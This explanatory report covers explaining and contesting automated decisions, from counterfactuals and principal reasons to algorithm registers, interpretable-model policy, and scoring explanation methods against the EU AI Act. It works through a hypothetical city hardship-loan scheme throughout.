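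An applicant who has found a mistake still needs someone to correct it. Schmude and colleagues interviewed experts about a French welfare model, and they also discussed how understanding a decision relates to challenging it. The model covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation.

The experts mostly valued explanation as a condition for contesting decisions, not for its own sake. They distinguished individual challenges from collective ones. A woman flagged for fraud may be able to show that her file is wrong. If the agency followed its rules correctly, she may have no case on her own, but information about whom the model tends to flag could support a class action or a public campaign against the whole system.

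The experts also distinguished courts from other routes, such as mediation or an ombudsperson. When the researchers asked them to sort 40 cards describing ways of explaining and contesting decisions, they often put transparency in one group but spread contestation across several, such as appeals, rectification and auditing. Several had never come across the research on designing systems that people can contest. One warned that an agency that did all this properly would be "submerged by requests".

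Some doubted explanations would help at all if the policy behind the model was the problem. One thought the woman in the example "doesn't stand a chance", because the model's indicators were biased against people like her and she could hardly change them.

These are opinions, although well-informed ones, and the user studies that Schmude and colleagues review are inconclusive. In one, explanations made people feel better informed but did not lead them to question the decision process. In another, counterfactual explanations exposed inconsistencies in the system, which led people to challenge it. Neither result shows that refused applicants who receive explanations win more appeals.

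### Naming the task first

Organisations often want "explainability" without saying how anyone will use it. For *Elucidating a ‘black-box’ transcends explaining the algorithm*, Rajiv (2023) interviewed 16 people at two Dutch national agencies and found that people often treated explainable AI as a single remedy for many different problems with introducing AI.

Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun argue that researchers have made a similar mistake. As Hullman explains in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, they want anyone who proposes an explanation method to name a task and describe how people will use the explanation to do it better. A task here means a decision under uncertainty. The loan caseworker must decide whether to lend without knowing whether the applicant will repay, and a scoring rule rates each result.

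Their framework starts from an ideal reasoner who makes perfect use of all available information. If this reasoner already has the applicant's file and the model's score, a SHAP explanation adds nothing, because software computed it from the same file and model. Such an explanation can therefore help only by getting an imperfect human to notice something already in the file. By contrast, telling the caseworker how likely the model is to be right could directly give her new information.

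The researchers then define three values, illustrated here with made-up numbers for the loan office. The office gains one point for each loan repaid and loses two for each loan not repaid. Of 100 applicants, 70 would repay, so lending to everyone scores 70 − 60 = 10.

- The *theoretic value* is the most that information about individual applicants could add. If the ideal reasoner would score 40 with all the files, it is 30 points.
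- The *potential complementary value* is what the files could add to the caseworkers' own judgment. If the ideal reasoner would score 36 using only the caseworkers' predictions, and 40 with the files as well, it is 4 points.
- The *behavioural value* is the improvement that an experiment finds when real caseworkers, who already have the file and the score, also get the explanation.

A two-point gain in an experiment would look trivial beside 30, but quite good beside 4. If either of the first two values is close to zero, researchers should choose another task before testing the explanation on anyone.

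The explanations in the fraud experiment may have performed poorly partly because there was little left for any explanation to reveal. The analysts saw mainly transactions for which the model's predictions were uncertain, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts did. That reason doesn't apply to the British consumers, who did better with one explanation than with another on the same five cases.

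The framework is easier to apply to a caseworker's task than to an applicant's rights. A reader of Hullman's post objected that people may deserve an explanation even when it makes decisions worse by the chosen measure, and Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the researchers have specified the task wrongly. An applicant's legal right to an explanation does not depend on how well she uses it. But she does have to decide whether to appeal, and an office could at least check whether its letters lead the right people to do so.

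### Bad screens and untrained users

Some of the poor results might be due to how the explanations were presented. The fraud analysts wanted to know how accurate earlier explanations had been and whether the highlighted features matched their team's usual practice, and one wanted all the important information in a single window. They also spent only a short time with each method and, unlike at work, received no feedback on their mistakes. They could well have learned to use the explanations better over several months.

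Poor presentation is a less likely explanation. The analysts rated the information much lower when the features were random or irrelevant, so they had evidently read the explanations and could tell good ones from bad, but their decisions were about the same. The British experiment used simple language and plain tables, and most people who saw the feature list understood which feature mattered most. This group still missed more of the algorithm's faults than people who saw the data overview. Belton and colleagues acknowledge that charts might work better than tables, but showing the algorithm's logic more clearly could also make people even more inclined to accept it.

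Training is more promising, though the employment counsellors had attended a face-to-face session about their system and could send the researchers questions at any time. The Colorado teams had practised with examples of when not to follow the score. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. A family with a long history may score high, but the agency should not investigate if the new report describes nothing the law counts as abuse or neglect. The workers also discussed each case as a group and knew that the score left out the latest allegation.

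Grimon and Mills did not test these arrangements separately, so it is uncertain how much the arrangements contributed. But they are cheap, and a city office could adopt them for its loan score without any explanation software.

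## Which formats would help an affected person understand and challenge a decision?

The hardship-loan applicant needs recourse if the refusal was right, and grounds for a challenge if it was wrong. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, successful recourse changes both the decision and the facts behind it, because she becomes someone who would repay and the office then lends to her. A successful challenge changes only the decision, because she would have repaid all along.

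She also needs different information to get a better result next time than to challenge the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that advice for next time has to concern things she can change, such as her income. Grounds for a challenge often concern things she can't change and the office should not have considered, such as her ethnicity. The office's interests differ too, since it gains if she becomes a reliable borrower but may prefer that she never finds its mistakes.

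None of the four formats that researchers and legislators have proposed works well for both understanding and challenging a decision. Showing the affected person the data the office used, and letting her find out how a correction would affect the decision, is probably the most useful step for a challenge and one of the easiest to take.

### Principal reasons

If the loan office followed American credit law and compared the applicant with those who only just passed, her letter would give two principal reasons, "missed payments" and "income".

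This format answers the legal question of what the main reasons for the decision were. With a points table, it takes almost no work to produce, because the office only has to subtract one number from another. An office with a black-box model also has to apply a post hoc method and check that the results are accurate.

Both reasons are true, but she can't do much with them. She doesn't learn how many missed payments the office counted, so she can't tell whether the number is wrong. She also doesn't learn how much more income would have been enough. Sometimes a list of reasons doesn't even show whether a factor should be higher or lower. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a hypothetical model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over people who have spent five or more.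 If a lender using this model gives "length of employment" as its reason, the applicant can't know whether to stay in their job or leave.

Replacing these lists with advice about the easiest change can hide what counted most against a person. Suppose a purchased model deducted 30 points because the applicant was a foreign citizen, but she could still have passed by earning slightly more. A letter about her income would not mention the deduction, whereas an accurate list of principal reasons would put it first. Barocas and colleagues find this particularly worrying because the American duty to give reasons is part of an anti-discrimination law.

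The office could fix much of this weakness by adding what it recorded and the figure it used for comparison: "We recorded three missed payments. Applicants who only just passed had one on average." The applicant can check the first number against her bank statements.

### The smallest change that would have been enough

A counterfactual explanation would tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with any one of these changes:

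- an income of €3,600 a month instead of €2,000
- no missed payments instead of three
- ten years at her address instead of four (she needs 16 points at 3 points a year, so five more whole years would leave her one point short)

Anyone can work these out from the loan formula. For a black-box model, software has to search for them. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell describe a search for the altered application x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

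λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her real application, f is the model and y′ is the score she needs, 50. The squared term grows as the altered application's score gets further from 50, and d measures how much that application differs from the real one. λ sets how much weight the squared term gets. The software raises λ and searches again until the altered application scores close enough to 50.

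A plain search can return impossible values. For the loan formula, it might propose a third of a missed payment, because that gives exactly 50 points. The software therefore has to try the permitted whole numbers separately.

#### Which change is smallest?

To compare euros with years, the software needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest this one as a first choice:

d = Σ |change in feature k| / MADₖ

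MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the distance from the median within which half of the applicants fall. An extra €1,600 therefore counts as a smaller change when incomes vary more. Because the formula adds up absolute differences rather than squared ones, it tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, which are easier to read.

Suppose two cities use the same loan formula but have different residents. Comparing only the three changes above gives:

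| Change | MAD in city A | Distance in city A | MAD in city B | Distance in city B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,600 more a month | €800 | 2 | €400 | 4 |
| Three fewer missed payments | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Six more years at the address | 1.5 years | 4 | 3 years | 2 |

City A would tell her to earn more, and city B would tell her to stay where she is for six years, even though her application and the formula are the same. A combination of changes would also work, such as one fewer missed payment and €1,000 more a month, which would bring her score to exactly 50.

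The choice of scale can matter even more. When Wachter and colleagues tried a cruder measure on a model that predicted law students' grades, some of the altered student records had impossible grade averages, such as −1.6.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) adds that counterfactuals take two basic forms, necessary reasons and sufficient reasons, and that nearly all existing methods produce a single family of sufficient ones. A clean payment record would be sufficient for the applicant to pass, but it isn't necessary, because she could pass with a higher income instead. She may not realise this if the office sends her only one counterfactual.

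#### From a changed number to a changed life

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that make this kind of advice look more useful than it is. Each can be false in the loan case.

- *A changed feature corresponds to something a person can do.* If the applicant moved to another town for a job at €3,600 a month, her years at her address would fall to zero and she would score only 38. If she stayed put for two years while her pay rose to €3,000, she would score 50 with a smaller raise than the letter suggested.
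- *The data show which changes are comparable.* An extra €1,600 a month may be a phone call away for one applicant and out of reach for another who looks after a sick parent, however widely incomes vary in the city.
- *Nothing else in her life depends on these features.* Six more years at the same address is bad advice for someone who needs to live nearer to her work. A letter about income alone also wouldn't warn her that moving costs points.
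- *The model is stable, rewards each step in the right direction, and answers only yes or no.* The office may have retrained its model or raised the threshold by the time she reapplies. If it also set interest rates by score, advice on how to get any loan might not help her get a cheap one.

Many counterfactuals are true at once, so someone has to choose which ones to send. A lender could choose the one that leads the customer to its most profitable interest rate. A well-meaning lender faces what Barocas and colleagues call the autonomy paradox. To give advice that suits the customer, it would need to know about her health, family and plans, and collecting that information would invade her privacy.

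They suggest that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations. Lawmakers could also consider legally requiring lenders to explain decisions in the customer's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Researchers could study which steps worked for earlier applicants in similar circumstances. This seems the most practical of the three ideas for a city office with several years of records.

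Counterfactuals show whether different data would have changed the result, which the European court suggested an organisation might explain. They take little compute and don't require the organisation to disclose its model. Making the advice dependable would be a greater burden. Wachter and colleagues suggest that an organisation could promise by contract to give the preferred decision to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. The applicant could then clear her record without worrying that the formula would change, but the office would have to lend to her even if it had since learned that people like her often default.

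Wachter and colleagues reply that a counterfactual still shows the affected person which data mattered to the decision she has already received, even if its advice turns out to be useless. This is true, but it helps her challenge the decision only if the office happens to send the right counterfactual.

### Which faulty decisions do counterfactuals expose?

In their August 2026 paper, Huang and Grote ask only for information good enough to make an organisation review a decision, not information good enough to overturn it. They then consider several ways a decision can go wrong.

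Counterfactuals work best for challenging discrimination. If a rejected job applicant would have been offered an interview had she been white, with everything else the same, she has a strong reason to demand a review. In Wachter and colleagues' law school example, every counterfactual the search produced for two Black students to reach an average predicted grade included changing their race to white, so the model's treatment of them depended on race.

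The same model's counterfactuals for white students never mentioned race. An organisation therefore can't cite a counterfactual that omits race as evidence that race played no part in the decision.

Testing one characteristic at a time also isn't enough. Huang and Grote describe a model that rejects a woman who isn't white. It would still reject her if she were a white woman or a man who isn't white, but would accept her if she were a white man. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check.

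Sometimes the person also has to show that the decision is linked to a forbidden ground for discrimination. Kyle Behm, whose case Huang and Grote discuss, had bipolar disorder and did badly on personality tests that employers used to screen applicants. The relevant counterfactual is that he would have got an interview with better test results. It doesn't include his illness, so he would still have to show that the illness affected his results and had too little to do with the job.

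Counterfactuals do less well when a model is accurate overall but wrong about one person. In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the hospital tells him that the prediction would be different if he ate meat. The model has learned that vegans often lack iron, but this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. The counterfactual would help him challenge the prediction only if he knew enough medicine to see why it doesn't fit him.

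Counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data. Suppose the loan office has recorded three missed payments by mistake. If it tells the applicant that she needed an income of €3,600, she has no reason to suspect the error. She will notice it at once if the office tells her that she needed to have no missed payments. Huang and Grote think an organisation should ask people to confirm the data it holds about them. Wachter and colleagues had argued that counterfactuals save people from checking tens of thousands of entries to find the few that mattered. Asking people to confirm their data is clearly better when there are only three features, but a person may need both methods when a bank holds years of transactions.

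#### Let her ask the questions

Huang and Grote propose letting the affected person ask a limited number of "what if" questions of her own. A caseworker who knows the model, the law and earlier cases would help her choose them, much as a doctor asks a patient about habits the patient hadn't connected with a headache.

A loan applicant might ask what would have happened if she had missed no payments, and learn that her application would have passed. If the lender had bought a model that used more features, she could also ask about a different postcode or nationality. Letting her choose the questions would give the lender less opportunity to pick the answers that suited it.

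A limit on the number of questions matters because people could use the answers to reconstruct the model. If the answers included scores, anyone who knew that the loan formula was a weighted sum could work out the whole formula from the applicant's own result and the answers to three well-chosen questions. That might do little harm, since a city can hardly claim that its rule for handing out public money is a trade secret. But a software supplier would want to keep its formula secret, and answers from some models can also reveal other people's data.

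The main drawbacks are the demand on caseworkers' time and the risk of gaming. Huang and Grote acknowledge that privileged people are usually better placed to exploit what they learn about a model, which could increase inequality. They reply that the alternatives, such as having independent institutions certify models as safe, leave individuals with no way to act for themselves. They don't settle how much staff time or gaming is tolerable, and their proposal is an untested outline. Researchers could test it by counting how often applicants with a known error in their file find it within, say, five questions.

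### Evidence that could reverse the refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations usually reveal only an error near a person's case, and propose three kinds of evidence about the case itself. A person can use any of the three to appeal to the organisation's own aim. For example, an office that wants to lend to people who will repay should want to know when it has misjudged an applicant.

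#### Wrong data

If the applicant has bank statements showing that she paid on time, how much they help depends on how many of the three entries she can disprove with them.

| Wrong entries the office corrects | Missed payments left | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 34 | Refuse |
| One | 2 | 40 | Refuse |
| Two | 1 | 46 | Refuse |
| Three | 0 | 52 | Lend |

Correcting all three entries reverses the refusal. The office can't easily object, because it would have to question the formula it used to refuse her. Correcting only two leaves her four points short, so by this standard she has no case yet. She would have one if the office had also understated her monthly income by €400, because correcting that too would bring her to exactly 50 points. Otherwise, the two corrections still make recourse much easier, because she needs €400 more a month instead of €1,600.

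She needs a copy of the recorded data and some way to run the model with corrected values to discover any of this. With both, she can answer the legal question of which data the office used and whether they are right. Both are easy to provide for a model with three features. The British experiment on credit decisions suggests that people are good at spotting wrong entries.

#### Facts the model left out

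The applicant might also have evidence about something the formula doesn't consider. Suppose 60% of people with her recorded details repay, and the office lends only when at least 80% do. She missed the payments during a long stay in hospital, from which she has fully recovered. If 85% of people with the same details and medical history repay, the office should lend to her by its own standard.

Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence*. They offer a proof that an ideal decision-maker who considers additional facts makes no more mistakes on average than one who doesn't. As stated, this holds for an office that lends whenever repayment is more likely than not. An office that requires an 80% chance of repayment in effect treats an unpaid loan as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Additional facts could lead that office to make more mistakes, but they can't raise the expected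 total when each mistake is weighted by how bad it is.

The office probably has no figures for borrowers who have been in hospital, so the applicant has to persuade an official that her history makes a difference, and the two may end up negotiating. People may also not realise that a fact is missing, as many did not in the British experiment. The office could ask applicants directly whether, for instance, illness, a new job or a bank error explains anything in the record.

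Someone then has to read the applicant's answer and be able to act on it. In a comment on Colorado's draft rules, published by Contestability, Thornhill asks for reviewers with authority to change the decision, protection from avoidable harm while the review is pending, and records, made during the review, of what the reviewer actually considered. These proposals go beyond the draft, but without them an applicant could send excellent evidence and never learn whether anyone had read it.

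#### Disagreement among equally good models

Equally good models can produce different decisions as well as different reasons. If an organisation repeated the training with different arbitrary choices, such as the starting random numbers, some of the resulting models would produce a different decision about the same person.

Suppose the office trains 100 such models, and 8 of them would approve the applicant while 92 would refuse her. Given her details, one of these answers is correct by the office's standard. If the correct answer is to refuse, 8 models are wrong, and if it is to approve, 92 are. At least 8% of the models are therefore wrong about her. The general rule is:

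share of wrong models ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

For someone who scored 49, the models might split 45 to 55, so at least 45% of them would be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to report this figure to each person.

It is easy to misread, though. The 8% is how often the office's way of building models gets her case wrong, not the chance that this refusal was a mistake. If refusing her was correct, the model that did so made no error, however many others disagreed. Near-unanimity doesn't prove a decision correct either, because all 100 models learned from the same records and may share the same fault. A large split is a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weak reason to reverse the decision automatically.

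It also takes the most work to produce of the three kinds of evidence, because the organisation has to train many models and make sure each would meet its fairness standards. If a committee agreed on the points, there is no training process to repeat.

#### Is this too much to ask?

Organisations will object that it costs too much to train spare models, let people query the real one and answer every letter about circumstances such as a hospital stay, and that doing so might expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest means little to people who can't get such evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

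Their reply is most convincing for wrong data and missing facts. The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data, and its right to express a view seems to cover new evidence. To cover disagreement among models, they rely on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and on an introductory passage about minimising errors, which Wachter and colleagues point out is not legally binding. A small office could reasonably provide the data check and the review first, and leave the 100 models to large lenders.

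### Reasons that somebody can check against the law

The applicant still can't tell from any of this whether the scheme's rules allowed the office to refuse her. Under the French duty to give reasons and the Italian ruling on teachers' posts, a public body must connect its decision to a legal rule. A letter that does this may look convincing even when the rule doesn't support the outcome, so it would help if software could check the connection.

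Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a check for CalFresh, California's version of the federal food assistance programme. "Neuro-symbolic" means that the system combines a neural network with formal logic. They first released the work in December 2025. It operates in three steps:

1. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates the state's eligibility manual into logical rules. Each rule keeps the number of the section it came from.
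2. The same model translates the county's explanation into the same logical vocabulary, and software adds the facts of the case.
3. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together, looks for contradictions. If it finds one, it lists the sections involved.

In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income exceeded the limit for a household of one. His monthly income was $2,678.41 ($728.11 from a part-time job and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits), and the system used a limit of $2,082. The solver found no contradiction. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation the same, the solver found a contradiction and identified the section on gross income.

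They tested 50 cases from public appeal decisions in this way, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Each case appeared once with its real outcome and once with the outcome reversed. The system classified about 98% of these correctly. It was worse at naming the right sections, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. F1 has a maximum of 1 and falls when the system misses relevant sections or names irrelevant ones.

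These results are less impressive than they sound because the faulty explanations were easy to spot. A reader can see without a solver that "your income is too high" is a strange reason for granting benefits. Real mistakes are more likely to involve an overlooked exception or the wrong limit. The hearing record in the San Diego case contains two limits, $1,354 and $2,082, for different categories of household. The man's income exceeded both, but for someone who earned $1,700, choosing the wrong limit could have changed the result of the check. A better test would use letters that a judge or hearing officer had found legally defective.

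#### Checking the loan letter

Suppose rule 4 of the city's scheme forbids loans to anyone who scores below 50. A letter that cites rule 4 and her score of 34 would pass the check. If the office cited rule 4 to refuse someone who scored 54, the solver would find a contradiction, because 54 isn't below 50.

A letter could also pass when it shouldn't. Suppose the office wrote that it had refused her a loan because she had lived in the city for less than five years, although the scheme has no such rule. A test that only detects contradictions might pass this letter, because the scheme doesn't require the office to give her a loan. The office would need a second test to check that every reason is based on a rule.

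The solver also can't consider whether rule 4 is a sensible way to run a hardship fund, which an Italian judge might ask. Legal rules often come with exceptions and conflicting aims. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, recommend formats that set out the arguments on each side. One such format expresses a legal precedent as a rule favouring one party, a rule favouring the other, and a third that settles which prevails. For the loan, this might be:

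- The fund exists to help residents in hardship, which favours lending to her.
- The fund must get its money back, which favours refusing her.
- The need for repayment prevails unless the applicant's difficulties were temporary and are over.

The applicant can see from this that her recovery from illness matters legally, which she couldn't have learned from her score, a list of principal reasons or a counterfactual.

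This format shows which rule allows the decision and whether that rule fits the case. Its main cost is legal work, because someone who knows the law has to check the translated rules and update them whenever a limit changes. A public body has to know its own rules anyway, so the extra cost may be modest for a small loan scheme, but it would be much larger for a benefits manual with many chapters.

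A more serious objection is that a letter can meet every legal requirement and still rest on false facts, or describe reasoning that had nothing to do with the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla say their system evaluates the explanation, not the decision, and can't replace legal judgment. Even so, a letter that states the rule and the facts gives the applicant something definite to test. If the office writes that she missed three payments and therefore scored 34, she can produce her bank statements and ask the office to recalculate her score.

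## Which formats would serve supervisors and public bodies?

The loan office's director and its supervisor have to judge a whole scheme, so better letters to applicants won't help them much. Researchers and regulators have proposed that such officials demand models people can read, limits on models people can't read, standard documents about each system, or tests of its results. Tests come closest to answering a supervisor's main questions, but they don't establish who is responsible or whether the law allows the rule.

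### Requiring a readable model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, is the best-known advocate of interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. In 2019 she and Joanna Radin proposed using a black-box model for such decisions only when no interpretable model is as accurate. *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, turns this into advice for governments, recommending that policymakers define "no-go" zones for post hoc explanations based on the type of use and its likely impact.

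Their example of a readable model is a loan rule under which an applicant's salary in thousands of dollars, minus her age, must be more than 20. An applicant under 40 who earns $60,000 gets the loan, and a 50-year-old who earns $40,000 doesn't. They chose the rule because it is simple, but it also shows why a readable model is useful to a supervisor. Anyone can see that each year of age lowers the score by one point, and can ask whether that is lawful.

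Readability depends on size, however. Witzel and colleagues admit that nobody could grasp a formula of this kind with 50 or 100 terms, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research that puts the limit at about seven rules. A law that required "interpretable" models without limiting their size would let a lender comply by using a formula that no one could follow.

Witzel, Gonnet and Snider run a company, PolyML, and their paper promotes the company's technique for choosing a few important features before anyone builds the model. They say the result is interpretable whatever the type of model. That seems too strong, because a neural network with five known inputs can still combine them in ways nobody can follow.

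### Does accuracy suffer?

Choosing an interpretable model over a black box sacrifices less accuracy than people often assume, at least for data in tables. Rudin and Radin describe a short rule for predicting whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years. It uses only age, sex and the number of previous crimes, and it was as accurate as COMPAS, the proprietary score that courts there used. *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens, 2023) compared interpretable and black-box models on nearly 100 datasets and found similar accuracy on almost 70% of them.

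The choice of model still mattered in a sizeable minority of cases. Readable models are also poorly suited to photographs, where the features are pixels, so the tax office looking for swimming pools probably has no readable alternative. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a trade-off between performance and explainability is likely but offer no measurements. They also cite a co-written report in which OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, doubts that complex models are always more accurate.

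An organisation can build both a complex model and a simpler one and compare them on its own data, so this question doesn't need a general answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors require a similar comparison, in which developers show how much a complex model improves on simpler ones in a variety of scenarios.

The choice is hard when the complex model is better. Suppose the loan formula wrongly refuses 80 people a year and a black-box model would wrongly refuse 60. A strict ban on black-box models would mean wrongly refusing 20 more people a year so that the other 60 could read the rule that refused them.

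### Letting a complex model in, with limits

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow exceptions in such cases. Their default is close to Rudin's, since they say supervisors could require inherently explainable models for critical activities, or at least sufficiently informative explanation methods. But a supervisor could waive the usual standard if a model performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and fell only a little short on explainability. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as:

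- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the outputs stay consistent when conditions change
- closer human oversight and continuous monitoring
- circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme situations
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if it develops a serious fault

They are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses, because a model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold too little. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter output floor.

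An output floor limits how far the result of a bank's own model can fall below that of the regulators' standard formulas. Under the international Basel III rules, the floor is 72.5% of the standard result once fully phased in. If the standard formulas give a bank €100 million of risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital it must hold, and its own model gives €60 million, the bank has to use €72.5 million. If the supervisor set a floor of 85% for complex models, the bank would have to use €85 million. The higher floor would reduce the bank's gain from using the model, but also the damage from an error that nobody understood.

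The city could borrow this idea by letting a black-box model approve people whom the formula refuses, but never refuse people whom the formula approves. Everyone who was turned down would then have failed a rule they could read. They might still ask why the black-box model hadn't approved them, and the office might not know.

Most of these safeguards protect banks and the financial system better than they protect applicants. A model can give consistent outputs and still routinely refuse the same kinds of applicants by mistake. A supervisor who grants a waiver would need separate tests to detect these errors.

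### Model cards and public registers

A model card is a short standard document that describes a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. An algorithm register is a public database of the systems that public bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, and by 2024 there were 69 such repositories worldwide, according to Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*. They describe a standard developed by a network of European cities, which is among the more demanding. An entry for the loan formula, using some of its fields, might look like this:

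| Field | Invented entry for the loan office |
|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 loans made from 2015 to 2022 |
| Data used in operation | Income, missed payments and years at address |
| Bias in the data (optional) | Few past borrowers were new to the city, and the office made no adjustment for this |
| Monitoring | Staff compare scores with repayments every January |
| Human intervention | A caseworker may override the score and must record why |
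| Objections | Applicants can write to the review desk within six weeks |

The third row would be valuable to a supervisor because it shows that the formula rests on little evidence about newcomers, information that no attribution would contain. But both taking part and filling in the field are optional.

Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but a statement can meet the Australian standard without reporting how often any of the agency's tools is wrong. The standard requires eight elements, including a contact address and the date of the last update. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency*, a machine-written summary of one agency's statement, reports that it includes all eight. The agency uses AI for office productivity and analytics, is extending a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and has no AI that the public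 deals with directly. It names its Branch Manager, Architecture, as the accountable official, so a supervisor would know whom to contact.

Other Australian agencies do worse with their AI transparency statements. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes research that found many of them hard to locate or not meaningful.

#### Do public bodies fill them in?

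The United Kingdom's experience suggests that public bodies publish records of their algorithmic tools mainly when they have to. The government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 and announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Very few were therefore published while the standard was voluntary. *Designing transparency for government AI* counts 125 records by spring 2026.

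Departments also met a target to publish records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. The deadline was the end of that year, and the target didn't cover the many public bodies attached to departments. Elena Hess-Rheingans, an official in charge of the work, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting doesn't mean teams will immediately send in their records.

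Dutch evidence is less encouraging. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen which found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and watchdogs found the information of limited use.

Registers may also omit the most sensitive systems. Amsterdam and Helsinki at first registered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out areas such as welfare fraud. The European Union's planned database of high-risk systems will keep entries on policing, migration and border control in a section closed to the public. The European Commission's guidelines give linear regression as an example of something that isn't an AI system, so a register that followed this definition might leave out simple formulas such as the loan formula or the points table that the Dutch agency used on students.

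Nieuwenhuizen did find one clear benefit, which was that having to register a system forced officials to consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. Registers may therefore help an agency's director more than they help outsiders. It is uncertain whether they increase public trust. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists a March 2026 evaluation of that question but gives no results.

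### Canada ties the explanation to the stakes

Canadian federal bodies have to complete a questionnaire before they automate decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* turns the answers into a score and assigns the project to one of four impact levels. The level depends partly on how a decision affects people's economic interests, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and fulfilling them doesn't lower the level.

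The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the agency to publish the results of the assessment and warn people before an automated system takes part in a decision. According to Witzel and colleagues, at levels II to IV the agency must also give people a meaningful explanation after it denies a service or takes regulatory action. The government amended the directive in 2025, and older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply (Etemad, 2026, *SCITUS*).

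Like the ranking the OCC suggests for banks, this approach puts the most effort where a mistake would do the most harm, however simple the model is. It is weaker on what an explanation should contain. Witzel and colleagues observe that the Canadian rules don't specify what is technically appropriate, so an agency could presumably send a list of attributions and treat that as sufficient.

### Six kinds of explanation

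The most detailed guidance on what explanations should contain comes from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and its national centre for data science, the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation. Each can cover the process (how the organisation built and runs the system) or the outcome in a particular case.

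| Type | What the loan office might report |
|---|---|
| Rationale | She scored 34, the threshold is 50, and her missed payments cost her 18 points |
| Responsibility | The director answers for the formula, and a named caseworker can review the refusal |
| Data | Her income came from the form, and the weights came from past loans |
| Fairness | How refusal rates differ between groups, and what the office did about it |
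| Safety and performance | How many borrowers with each score repaid |
| Impact | What a refusal means for her, and how the office tracks the effects on residents |

An attribution would fill part of the first row, so an office that bought explanation software and did nothing more would leave the other five rows empty.

The guidance recommends layering explanations, so that people first see the types that matter most to them and can then ask for the rest. The applicant's letter might start with rationale, data and responsibility, while a supervisor would probably turn first to fairness and performance. Government Transformation's *Algorithmic transparency promotes public trust around AI* describes how the UK's recording standard began with a similar design, a short account for the public followed by a technical one.

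The list has no separate entry for the legal rule behind a decision, so a French authority or an Italian ministry would have to add one. The guidance is also not binding. ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes it as good practice, not a statutory code. According to ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the regulator is reviewing the guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025.

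### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

A supervisor might prefer a simple list of approved explanation methods. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* comes close to offering one. The researchers gave ten post hoc methods marks from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation includes only features that really mattered and whether it stays stable. They then decided which properties each part of the AI Act requires and gave them weights (λ) of 1 if mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if partly required. The properties fall into three categories, and a method's score in each is a weighted average:

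category score = Σ (λ × mark ÷ 5) / Σ λ

The overall score is the plain average of the categories that the provision requires. For Article 86, the affected person's right to an explanation, SHAP's marks work out as follows:

- Faithfulness: two marks of 5 give 1.00.
- Robustness: 4 for stability and 4 for resistance to manipulation give 0.80.
- Complexity: 3 for brevity gives 0.60.

The average is 0.80. The same sums for some of the other methods give:

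| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
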